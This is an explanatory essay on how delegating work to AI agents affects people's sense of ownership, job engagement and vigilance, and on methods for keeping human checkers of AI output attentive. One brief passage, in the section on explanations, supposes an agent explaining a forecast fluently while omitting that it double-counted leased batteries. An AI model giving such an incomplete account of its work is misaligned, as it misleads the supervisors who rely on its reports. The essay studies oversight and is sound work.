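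The study gives only limited evidence that AI leaves people's sense of deciding unchanged. People with only a notepad scored no higher than anyone else, even though they had no AI to share decisions with. Their ratings may have reflected the strict time limit or the fixed task, in which case the scale would have been poor at detecting a loss of control caused by AI. The participants were also members of the public with no real negotiation ahead of them. Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study were in the analysis, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% depending on the interface. People who disliked the way they had to work may have been more likely to leave.

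A weaker feeling of ownership is not necessarily a harm, because it may be accurate. If the AI did much of the reasoning, people are right to agree less strongly that the result "reflected my own reasoning". In the Greenfields trial, many analysts felt that the recommendation was mainly their own, although the agent's leanings largely predicted it.

Ownership may still affect what people do next. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues cite research by Chi, Rietsche and colleagues in which goals written by AI were initially better than people's own, but people were less committed to them and less likely to follow through. An analyst who doesn't feel the battery report is theirs might be slower to correct it when new sales figures come out. The negotiation study didn't test this, because the task ended with the written answers.

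In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. Respondents tended to feel that work was theirs if they had led, revised or rewritten it, but not if they had only approved it. One respondent said of a task that didn't feel like their own, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." An analyst who approves sixty web searches might also feel that the work isn't theirs.

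Doing the work by hand mattered less to people's sense of ownership than understanding it. Only 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done the task they felt they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they felt they didn't own. Two people who had wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw felt strong ownership of books that AI illustrated. But one respondent who couldn't follow most of the code an AI had written felt no responsibility for it and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it later.

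Wei and colleagues recruited through their own networks and received only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users, so these patterns are best treated as hypotheses. They could still help explain the results of the negotiation study, where people could choose the questions but had little time in 15 minutes to revise the AI's answers or put them in their own words.

*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on an experiment with 408 people, reports that using AI reduced meaning and ownership, but less so for people who were already satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps these people have other sources of meaning at work, so losing one affects them less.

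### Evidence in favour of delegation

For many tasks, a sense of ownership matters little. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, the tasks that people did not feel were their own were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could have done themselves but preferred to hand over. Someone who feels no attachment to a reformatted bibliography has lost nothing of value. The extra enjoyment people got from copying AI text also suggests this, at least for short tasks.

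Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, a much larger study, linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their Claude sessions from May and June 2026. People with a higher share of automated sessions, in which they asked Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their work over the next year. This was true of all six aspects the survey covered: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job.

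These answers suggest that people can delegate heavily without feeling that their work is losing its substance. Heavy delegators were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say that they were learning more. As Anthropic acknowledges, the answers don't show whether they were actually learning more.

However, all six questions are about how people expect AI to affect their work, and none measures satisfaction with a result, enjoyment, intrinsic motivation or ownership. A programmer might expect higher pay and still find the day's work tedious, or might expect more meaningful work because the current tasks are dull enough to delegate.

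The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. Anthropic found that the results barely changed after it adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but early adoption is only a rough indicator of enthusiasm. The survey could reach only current users, so it may have missed people who tried delegating, hated it and stopped using Claude. It also left out users with fewer than five sessions, and women made up only 12% of the sample. Anthropic also sells Claude and benefits if people associate delegation with optimism.

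Anthropic's "automated" category is also broader than full delegation, because it includes feedback loops. Its example is a person who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone. Checking and correcting a result this way is a light form of steering. Some of the optimism among "automated" users may come from people who stay involved like this.

### What people want to keep

Asking people directly gives a more mixed picture. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine activities, one from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

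People chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of ratings, "none" in 16.0%, and something in between in the rest. The share choosing full handover was 11.1% for work tasks, 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for travel. These figures describe what people wanted from a hypothetical system, not what they would do after a month with one that worked well. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more.

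People wanted less automation when they worried that it would make life less exciting or fulfilling, but their preferences were much more strongly associated with trust in the AI. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more desired automation on a five-point scale, while each extra point of worry about fulfilment went with 0.08 points less. If trust drives these preferences, people may become willing to hand over much more work as agents become more reliable, even if they still regret losing some of it.

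Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. The answers clearly support involvement: about 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside them, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. But only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. Perhaps people assume they will have the final say, or perhaps most of them care more about taking part in the work than about approving it.

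In Anthropic's survey, people's hopes for the next decade were similarly mixed. Over half wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, wanted their careers to still matter, or hoped for new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work. These hopes are compatible as long as the tedious tasks are the ones AI does well.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh a worker's enjoyment of a task against an AI's better performance on it. They asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100.

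The researchers fitted a model in which the chance of giving the project to the person rises with

*a × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + b × (person's enjoyment)*

plus a constant. The ratio *a/b* is an exchange rate: the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. In the first experiment, with 200 people, it was 3.46. In the second, the researchers also told 600 people whether each project's stakes were low, medium or high, and the rate rose with the stakes.

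Suppose an agent would be 10 points more accurate than the analyst at building the battery forecast, and the analyst would enjoy building it 50 points more than their usual work. Leaving aside the constant, the model predicts these choices:

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per accuracy point | Enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy | Who is more likely to get the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
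| Low | 2.96 | 30 | Analyst |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 | Analyst |
| High | 6.11 | 61 | Agent |

People gave more weight to sparing a worker an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one. In the first experiment, about four points of extra enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, but about three points of dislike were enough. If the analyst were 10 points more accurate than the agent at checking citations, a manager who chose this way would give the job to the agent once the analyst's dislike of it passed about 30 points.

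The exact rate shouldn't be taken too literally, because a "point of enjoyment" has no natural size. The enjoyment figures went up to 100 in either direction, while the accuracy differences went up to only 35. Someone who gave the two equal weight over the ranges they saw would have an exchange rate of about 2.9, not far from the measured 3.46. The change with stakes is more informative, because the rate roughly doubled while the scales stayed the same.

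The participants were also choosing for somebody else, in an imaginary company, with nothing at stake themselves. They might accept a smaller loss of accuracy if their own bonus depended on it, or a larger one if the enjoyment were theirs. The researchers told them that the accuracy figures already allowed for the worker's effort, so participants who followed the instructions seem to have valued the enjoyment itself rather than any improvement in performance it might bring.

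An AI system might assign work differently than people would. Collins and colleagues gave 21 language models the same decisions. When the stakes were low, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, 19 gave it less weight, and five never let enjoyment outweigh accuracy. If a company asks an agent to divide a project between the agent and the company's staff, the agent could strike a different balance from the one managers would choose.

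This trade-off will come up more often if AI gets better at work that people like. Collins and colleagues cite research by Ranjit and colleagues (2026) on AI's spread into tasks that people may enjoy, and warn that AI could take over many of people's favourite tasks and leave them to verify its output, which they may like less. The exchange rates suggest that, at high stakes, an AI more than about 16 points more accurate than the worker would usually get the project, even if the worker's enjoyment were at the top of the scale. If managers choose as these participants did, an analyst who loves building forecasts will keep the important ones only while the AI's lead in accuracy is small.

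## Whether supervisory jobs keep people engaged

When an AI agent takes over an analyst's forecasting, and later the drafting, the analyst's job becomes mostly directing the agent and checking its output. People's feelings about a single AI-assisted task aren't enough to predict how they would feel about that job after a year, because a dull hour matters little in a varied week and the novelty of a new tool wears off. Research on what makes whole jobs motivating long predates language models, and there is some evidence from factories and drone bases about jobs in which people mainly supervise machines.

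### A score for jobs

The best-known theory comes from Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*. They proposed that people motivate themselves when they learn that they have personally done well at something they care about. For that to happen, people must find the work worthwhile, feel responsible for the outcome and know how it turned out. Hackman and Oldham traced these three states to five characteristics of a job:

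| Characteristic | Meaning | What it helps people feel |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls on many different skills | That the work is worthwhile |
| Task identity | The person completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome | That the work is worthwhile |
| Task significance | The work makes a real difference to other people | That the work is worthwhile |
| Autonomy | The person decides when and how to do the work | Responsible for the outcome |
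| Feedback | Doing the work shows the person how well they are doing it | Informed about the results |

They combined the five ratings into a score for how motivating a job is likely to be:

*score = (variety + identity + significance)/3 × autonomy × feedback*

With ratings from 1 to 7, the score can range from 1 to 343. The ratings below are invented. They describe one analyst who writes market reports, one who steers an agent as it writes them, and one who only approves finished reports.

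| | Writes reports | Steers an agent | Approves finished reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Identity | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Significance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Feedback | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Score | 144 | 100 | 12 |
| Simple sum | 28 | 24 | 13 |

Significance is the same in all three jobs because the reports matter equally to clients. But the approver receives a report that the agent planned, can only accept it or send it back, and rarely learns whether its advice was good.

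Steering could score at least as high as writing. If the analyst could see within minutes how each correction changed the forecast, the feedback rating might rise from 4 to 6, and the steering job would score 150. The same improvement would raise the approver's score to only 24.

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score correlated at 0.43 with general job satisfaction and at 0.24 with managers' ratings of how well people worked. Employees rated both their jobs and their own satisfaction, which may partly explain why the first correlation is higher. The model also predicts that people with a strong desire to learn and develop will respond most to a rich job, so some people would presumably mind the approver's job much less than others.

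Later research has supported the five characteristics but found no evidence for multiplying them, and a simple sum now looks like the safer measure. The writer's job scores 12 times as high as the approver's when the terms are multiplied, but only about twice as high when they are added. The three jobs rank in the same order either way. There is now less support for the idea that a near-zero rating for autonomy or feedback is enough to ruin an otherwise good job.

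### Watching machines for a living

A job that consists of watching for rare problems can be both boring and exhausting. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed research on how demanding people find such tasks, what happens in the brain during them and how much stress they cause. They concluded that keeping watch is hard work, whereas psychologists had long thought it restful and blamed the vigilance decrement (the decline in detection over time) on understimulation. People became less engaged and more distressed as they kept watch, especially when the task was more difficult.

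Researchers disagree about how far this applies outside the laboratory, as Wohleber (2019) describes in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays for lapses in attention, because they bore people and take away their sense of agency, and real workplaces may not resemble them. Warm has argued since the 1990s that automation makes lapses more likely however good the display is, because operators now monitor what they used to control. An analyst checking an agent's report has more interesting material than someone watching a pointer on a blank dial. That should help if Hancock is right, but it may not help much if the problem is having nothing to control.

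Some real monitoring jobs are dull. MIT News reports that operators of Predator drones can work shifts of up to 12 hours, mostly watching and waiting while automated systems keep the aircraft flying. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) simulated this kind of work by having people supervise several unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted almost half the time.

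The distraction did less harm than one might expect. The best performer gave the task at least partial attention for most of the session. But the second-best, who performed only 1% worse, was distracted for almost a third of it and kept up by checking the system periodically. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

That is more reassuring about performance than about engagement, because the second-best operator did the job well while thinking about something else for much of the time. An employer might be happy with that, but someone who wants interesting work probably wouldn't be. Developers who start another task while an agent runs are in a better position, because the other task is also part of their job.

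### Operators who could fix the machine

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, tested a change to the jobs of factory workers who operated computer-controlled assembly machines. At first, the operators ran and monitored the machines, and specialists such as engineers dealt with any problems. The operators then took over responsibility for most problems.

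Downtime fell after the change, especially on the systems that ran least predictably. Operators also reported more intrinsic job satisfaction and less pressure.

The fall in pressure is surprising, since the operators had taken on more responsibility. Perhaps waiting beside a stopped machine for an engineer is more stressful than repairing it. In terms of the job characteristics model, the operators probably gained variety, autonomy and feedback at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. A redesign also brings attention from managers and researchers, which can raise satisfaction for a while. But attention alone wouldn't easily explain why downtime fell most on the least predictable machines, where operators probably had the most problems to fix.

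The old arrangement is most like letting an analyst only approve or reject a report. The new one is closer to steering, because an analyst who finds a double-counted lease can trace it, correct it and see the forecast change.

Wall, Corbett and colleagues, in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, proposed that the psychological effects of such machines depend on how much control operators have, how much thinking the job requires, how much responsibility they carry for production, and how much contact they have with other people. Hackman and Oldham's five job characteristics don't include contact with other people, but it mattered to people who supervised an AI system.

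### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany, where 159 students discussed their exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

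By the second workshop, all eight tutors had described the task as repetitive. They called it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". Tutors also felt remote from the students when reading the conversations, and one said that it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". Helping students gave the tutors' work its meaning, but in this task the assistant did the helping.

The tutors also didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check how good the comments were before letting them affect students, so the researchers used them only once in the three months, in week 9, to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

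Workload and autonomy caused much less trouble. Tutors found the demands manageable and had considerable freedom in how they judged the conversations. One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not that it took time. Reducing the number of reviews would not have addressed such complaints.

The job characteristics model predicts roughly this for a job with plenty of autonomy but little variety or feedback. The exceptions also fit the model. One tutor described commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour as "empowering" and "a dopamine hit", and others enjoyed what they learned from the conversations. Faas and colleagues see a risk in relying on this learning to keep tutors interested, because tutors who learn how to explain statistics from the assistant may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

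When the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions, they also added several features to the tutors' interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, for example by length, save them for later and share them with each other. They could also send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The results were mixed:

- Seven of the eight valued the filter, which let them choose the conversations that interested them.
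- The sharing page gave tutors "a sense of community", in one tutor's words, yet all but one rated the task as no more social than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors notice what had been missing.
- Ratings of mastery, which covers understanding the system and one's role in overseeing it, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the other. But in the second workshop, all eight were still unsure what effect their comments had.

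The tutors also had a problem unrelated to the interface, which was that nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, for instance how much of a hint it should give. Each tutor therefore applied a personal standard, and one noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that software can display a standard or help people discuss one, but somebody in charge has to set it. A firm that asked analysts to approve reports without saying what makes a report good enough would create the same problem.

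The study covered eight people on one course, who had the new features for only about three weeks, so it is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. The questionnaire responses were also milder than the workshop comments, with no clear difference in how stimulating tutors found tutoring and oversight. Complaints may have spread in group discussion, or the questions may have missed what bothered people. Reading five conversations a week is also only a small part of a job. Someone who did it all day would have no teaching to make up for the isolation, though they might mind it less if they had chosen the job.

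### What companies report

Studies of ordinary workplaces cover many more people but look at each job less closely. Armstrong and Shah (2026) and their colleagues at MIT studied more than twenty companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing for *Humans in the Loop*. Companies that had introduced generative AI increasingly asked professional and technical workers to supervise a process instead of carrying it out. For example, some customer service representatives now oversee a customer's exchange with a bot instead of talking to the customer.

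Supervisory jobs have always varied in quality. Armstrong and Shah point out that people generally consider operating a nuclear plant or an aerospace system interesting and well paid, if intense, while jobs overseeing automated factory equipment often pay less and are harder to fill. They see a similar range emerging with generative AI, where some workers do tedious reviews of its output and others interpret and troubleshoot information, which takes more skill and is more engaging.

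*Humans in the Loop* concludes that employers have a lot of choice over the kind of job they create. A Google grant helped fund the research, and the conclusion suits a company that sells AI because it places responsibility for bad jobs on customers. But the factory study supports the conclusion, since operators became more satisfied with their jobs after their employer changed who was allowed to fix the machines. The paper describes early experiments, mainly through interviews, and acknowledges that AI's effect on job quality is still largely unclear.

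Anthropic's staff may show where some of these jobs are heading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have taken on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring sequences of automated tasks.

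*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent needs human input. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

These figures measure how people spend their time, but not whether they like it. Building a monitoring tool probably offers more variety than reading transcripts. More meetings could mean welcome contact with colleagues, or just more output to coordinate. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since its staff build the agents they supervise and many presumably joined because AI interests them.

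### More satisfied and more strained

The largest survey, from Boston Consulting Group's (BCG's) 2026 report on AI at work, covered 11,749 workers in 14 markets. Among people who used AI regularly, 67% said it had improved their job satisfaction, but 41% reported a heavier cognitive load. BCG calls this combination a "joy paradox".

The two percentages don't show that the same people felt both. Even if both refer to regular users, which is unclear from the announcement, the overlap could be anywhere from 8% (67 + 41 − 100) to 41%. If it were 8%, there would be hardly any paradox, because AI would mostly have pleased and strained different workers.

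In BCG's survey, 47% of respondents said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. Only 30% said that agents were already part of their workflows, so for many of the 47%, "managing AI" must mean something like prompting a chatbot and editing its answers. The 67% covers regular users of every kind, including people who only ask AI to polish their emails, so it doesn't measure satisfaction with supervising agents in particular.

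The survey also gives some support to delegation. Among regular users in white-collar jobs without management duties, 42% said AI saved them at least a full working day each week. Delegating whole tasks doesn't have to reduce someone's job to approving output. An analyst who delegates routine reports and uses the extra day to interview battery installers might have more variety and autonomy than before. However, 66% said they received little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved, and more than half didn't use it for strategic work.

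In a different study, published in *Harvard Business Review*, researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, looked more closely at strain by surveying 1,488 full-time US workers. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced the mental fatigue that the researchers call "AI brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

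*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Its example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. This suggests that steering is more tiring than delegating, at least when it involves a lot of reading.

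These are associations in a single survey. People with complicated jobs may both oversee AI more closely and be more tired for other reasons. The differences are also hard to interpret because they are percentages of ratings. The study also found that 34% of people who reported brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who didn't report it. Since so many people without brain fry also intended to leave, most of the wish to leave probably had other causes.

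ITPro reports that 26% of people in marketing had experienced brain fry, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% in management and leadership. Supervising is a manager's job, so if supervision itself caused the fatigue, one might expect managers to report more of it. They may be better at delegating, or they may do less of the close reading that tires people in marketing.

Workers can also fill the time that AI saves with more work. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led at a technology company with 200 employees. AI increased people's workloads there and weakened the boundary between work and the rest of their lives, which led to more burnout.

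### Why surveys look better than the laboratory

BCG's survey gives a more positive picture of job satisfaction than laboratory studies such as Mackworth's clock test, partly because of who answered. The 67% who said AI had improved their job satisfaction is a share of regular users, so it leaves out people who tried AI, disliked it and stopped using it regularly. About 74% of the workers without management duties were regular users. If the 67% applied to them and nobody else had gained, AI would have improved satisfaction for about half of all such workers. That is still far more than the laboratory studies would lead one to expect.

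Novelty probably contributes too. The share of these workers who use AI regularly has risen by more than 20 percentage points within two years, so many of them are fairly new to it. BCG reports that the early enjoyment fades within a year unless the company has a clear strategy for AI. People in laboratory experiments don't get this early enjoyment, because the tasks are tedious from the start. This is often deliberate, since researchers studying lapses of attention need tasks that produce them.

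BCG also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells advice on strategy and on redesigning work. In its survey, it credits a clear strategy with raising AI's measurable business impact by 25 percentage points, compared with about five for better tools. High satisfaction encourages companies to adopt AI, while reports of strain give them a reason to pay for help. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and a firm that only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to have published research on brain fry. But BCG was involved in both the encouraging survey and the worrying one, so they don't independently confirm each other.

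Another possibility is that the surveys and the experiments describe different kinds of work. Drone operators in the simulation had almost nothing to do for 10 to 30 minutes at a time, whereas workers who reported brain fry felt there were "too many decisions to make", as Julie Bedard of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg. Someone who directs an AI system sets goals, chooses between drafts and quickly sees the result, which should provide much of the autonomy and feedback that passive monitoring lacks. The factory operators' experience is consistent with this.

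This explanation is plausible and could account for much of the gap, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would require randomly assigning people in similar jobs either to direct an agent or only to approve its finished work, and following them long enough for the novelty to wear off. The tutors come closest to the second group. They had freedom and a light workload but no visible influence, and they were bored within weeks.

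If active direction makes the difference, better agents could make supervisory jobs less engaging. The factory operators' new responsibilities reduced downtime most on the least predictable machines. As agents make fewer mistakes, analysts will have fewer faults to find and fix, and their interest in the job will depend more on planning the work and making judgement calls. If the agent also proposes the plans and judgements, and the analyst usually agrees, the job could gradually change from steering to approving without anyone redesigning it.

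## Ways to keep supervisors attentive and how well they work

An analyst whose job has shifted from steering an AI to approving its reports still has to notice the occasional wrong one. Researchers have tried to help by changing when people see the AI's answer, what they see with it, what they are held accountable for, what they practise on and how often the agent interrupts them. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour or less and used students or online workers, so they are better evidence about how to get someone to check carefully once than about how to keep them checking carefully for a year.

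### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment they decide, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, workers saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing versions, they had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

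| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, on meals it got wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was only one point higher. They did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done about five points worse on the rest. At those rates, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong about fewer than one meal in five. That threshold is rough because the overall difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing is less useful with a very accurate AI.

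Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, but the average ratings barely show this. On a five-point scale of wanting to use the system often, the forcing versions scored 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, which is not a significant difference. People did find the forcing versions significantly more complex. The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked or trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could exist because trusting people follow an AI more readily whatever the interface.

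Delaying access to AI doesn't help if people do nothing while they wait, so *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested making access depend on what people had written. The 398 participants wrote a short essay about the four-day working week, based on summaries of four sources. One group used Engage-to-Unlock, an assistant that offered guidance from the start but would not write text for the essay until the draft contained a position and a supporting claim. Another group had a chatbot that would write from the start. Everyone then worked without AI to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of which misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

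People using Engage-to-Unlock spent about five minutes longer on the essay than the chatbot group and about five minutes less checking the passages, so the total time was the same. They took 27% of their essay's wording directly from the AI, compared with 47% for the chatbot group. They reported more effort, but their satisfaction and sense of ownership didn't differ detectably. They were no better at telling flawed passages from sound ones, so the benefit was faster checking without a detectable loss of accuracy.

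It is less clear that writing first, and not just the delay, caused this. Su and colleagues included a group whose assistant began writing after a matched delay, whatever the participants had written by then. The Engage-to-Unlock group checked the passages about three minutes faster than this group. However, the researchers recruited the matched group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault prevented 14 of its 94 members from ever getting the writing feature they were supposed to have.

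An analyst can use the same idea without special software by writing down a rough market size and a preferred trend before opening the agent's draft. If the agent's estimate is twice as large, the analyst has a reason to check the filings. This method protects judgement calls less well. In the Greenfields trial, analysts who had already taken a side still usually switched when the agent disagreed. A written first answer at least records that they changed their mind, so they can ask themselves whether the change was justified.

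### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can expose an AI's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations with 1,626 online workers. The workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

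For the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level got 89%. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence on any of the three tasks.

The average combines two effects that roughly cancelled out. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. For the book reviews, it improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

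Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a reason for such disappointing results. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people have little reason to check it. The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

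Highlighting the route on the maze made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, but only in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve by hand. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") worked less well than the highlighted route and no better than giving no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the route changed colour where it broke through a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

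People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. The bonus for checking emissions figures had made no difference, perhaps because many workers didn't know enough to find the errors, whereas anyone can see a line crossing a wall.

These results fit the earlier inequality for when a check is worth making. A good explanation reduces the effort of checking, and a reward increases the loss from an error. But the maze routes always revealed the mistake, which an agent's explanations may not do. An agent can explain fluently how it reached $4 billion without mentioning that it counted leased batteries twice. The analyst would probably learn more from a link to the right page of the filing, with the figure marked. Such a link is close to the highlighted route, while three paragraphs defending the estimate are more like the list of turns.

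### Making people answer for their accuracy

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published another experiment with their simulated flight task, in which some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for a different part of the job, such as tracking the moving target, did not reduce these errors in the same way.

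*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a compatible result from a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Accountability did less for professionals. In the cockpit simulation by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that a researcher can add little, whereas students in experiments usually answer to nobody. Conscientious pilots may also be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check, in which case an employer couldn't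 produce the same behaviour by announcing a review.

Accountability can also distort people's judgement. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes decide worse when they anticipate a third party's preferences. An analyst whose manager likes optimistic forecasts might check the agent's pessimistic figures and accept the optimistic ones unchecked. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before deciding, don't know the audience's views and expect to explain how they reached their decision.

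For the market report, a manager could tell the analyst in advance that they will discuss three of its figures, without saying which. The analyst would then need to know where every important figure came from. This would take the manager perhaps twenty minutes per report. Judging the analyst by the number of reports delivered, or only by whether the client complained, would not reward careful checking.

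### Practice with failures

Warning people that a system can fail takes little effort, but having them experience a failure seems to work better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, half experienced faults that the system missed, while the rest were only warned that it might miss some.

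People who had experienced the misses later monitored the plant more closely for faults without an alarm, and made fewer omission errors. But they didn't check the system's diagnoses more carefully, and made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned about the particular way the system had failed without becoming more careful in general, so training would need to include wrong diagnoses too. Related work suggests that seeing wrong recommendations in training leads people to check later ones more thoroughly, though some still check too little.

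An analyst could practise on an agent's old reports that contain known errors. The errors should include a restatement the agent left out, a sale it defined wrongly and figures it copied from the wrong year. Preparing the reports takes time, and they will go out of date as agents improve and start making different mistakes.

A company shouldn't assume that a training course has solved the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training can't prevent automation bias, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though they had been trained. But a programme that only reduces errors could still be worthwhile.

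### Planting known errors

Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags while airport screeners work, then tells them whether they caught the weapons. Screeners therefore see weapons more often, which should make them less likely to give up searches too soon. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback. But people also became more willing to report a target in general, so false alarms can increase. In a market report, a false alarm could lead a supervisor to change a correct figure.

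Planted errors can also be used to measure how well someone checks. Suppose a colleague secretly changes 20 figures in the battery report, and the analyst finds 12 of them along with nine of the agent's own errors. If the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, the analyst catches about 60% of both. The agent then made about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 errors, and about six are still in the report.

This estimate is very uncertain. The analyst caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors undetected. The estimate also depends on which errors the colleague plants. An analyst who finds every planted typing mistake may still miss the leases, much as the workers who checked emissions figures mostly missed errors of definition.

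A planted error could reach the client unless the colleague keeps a list and restores the correct figures before the analyst signs off, or plants errors only in a copy. Planting errors in every report could also waste the analyst's time and cause resentment. A few test reports a year would probably show whether someone's checking had deteriorated, but they would be too rare to keep anyone alert from day to day.

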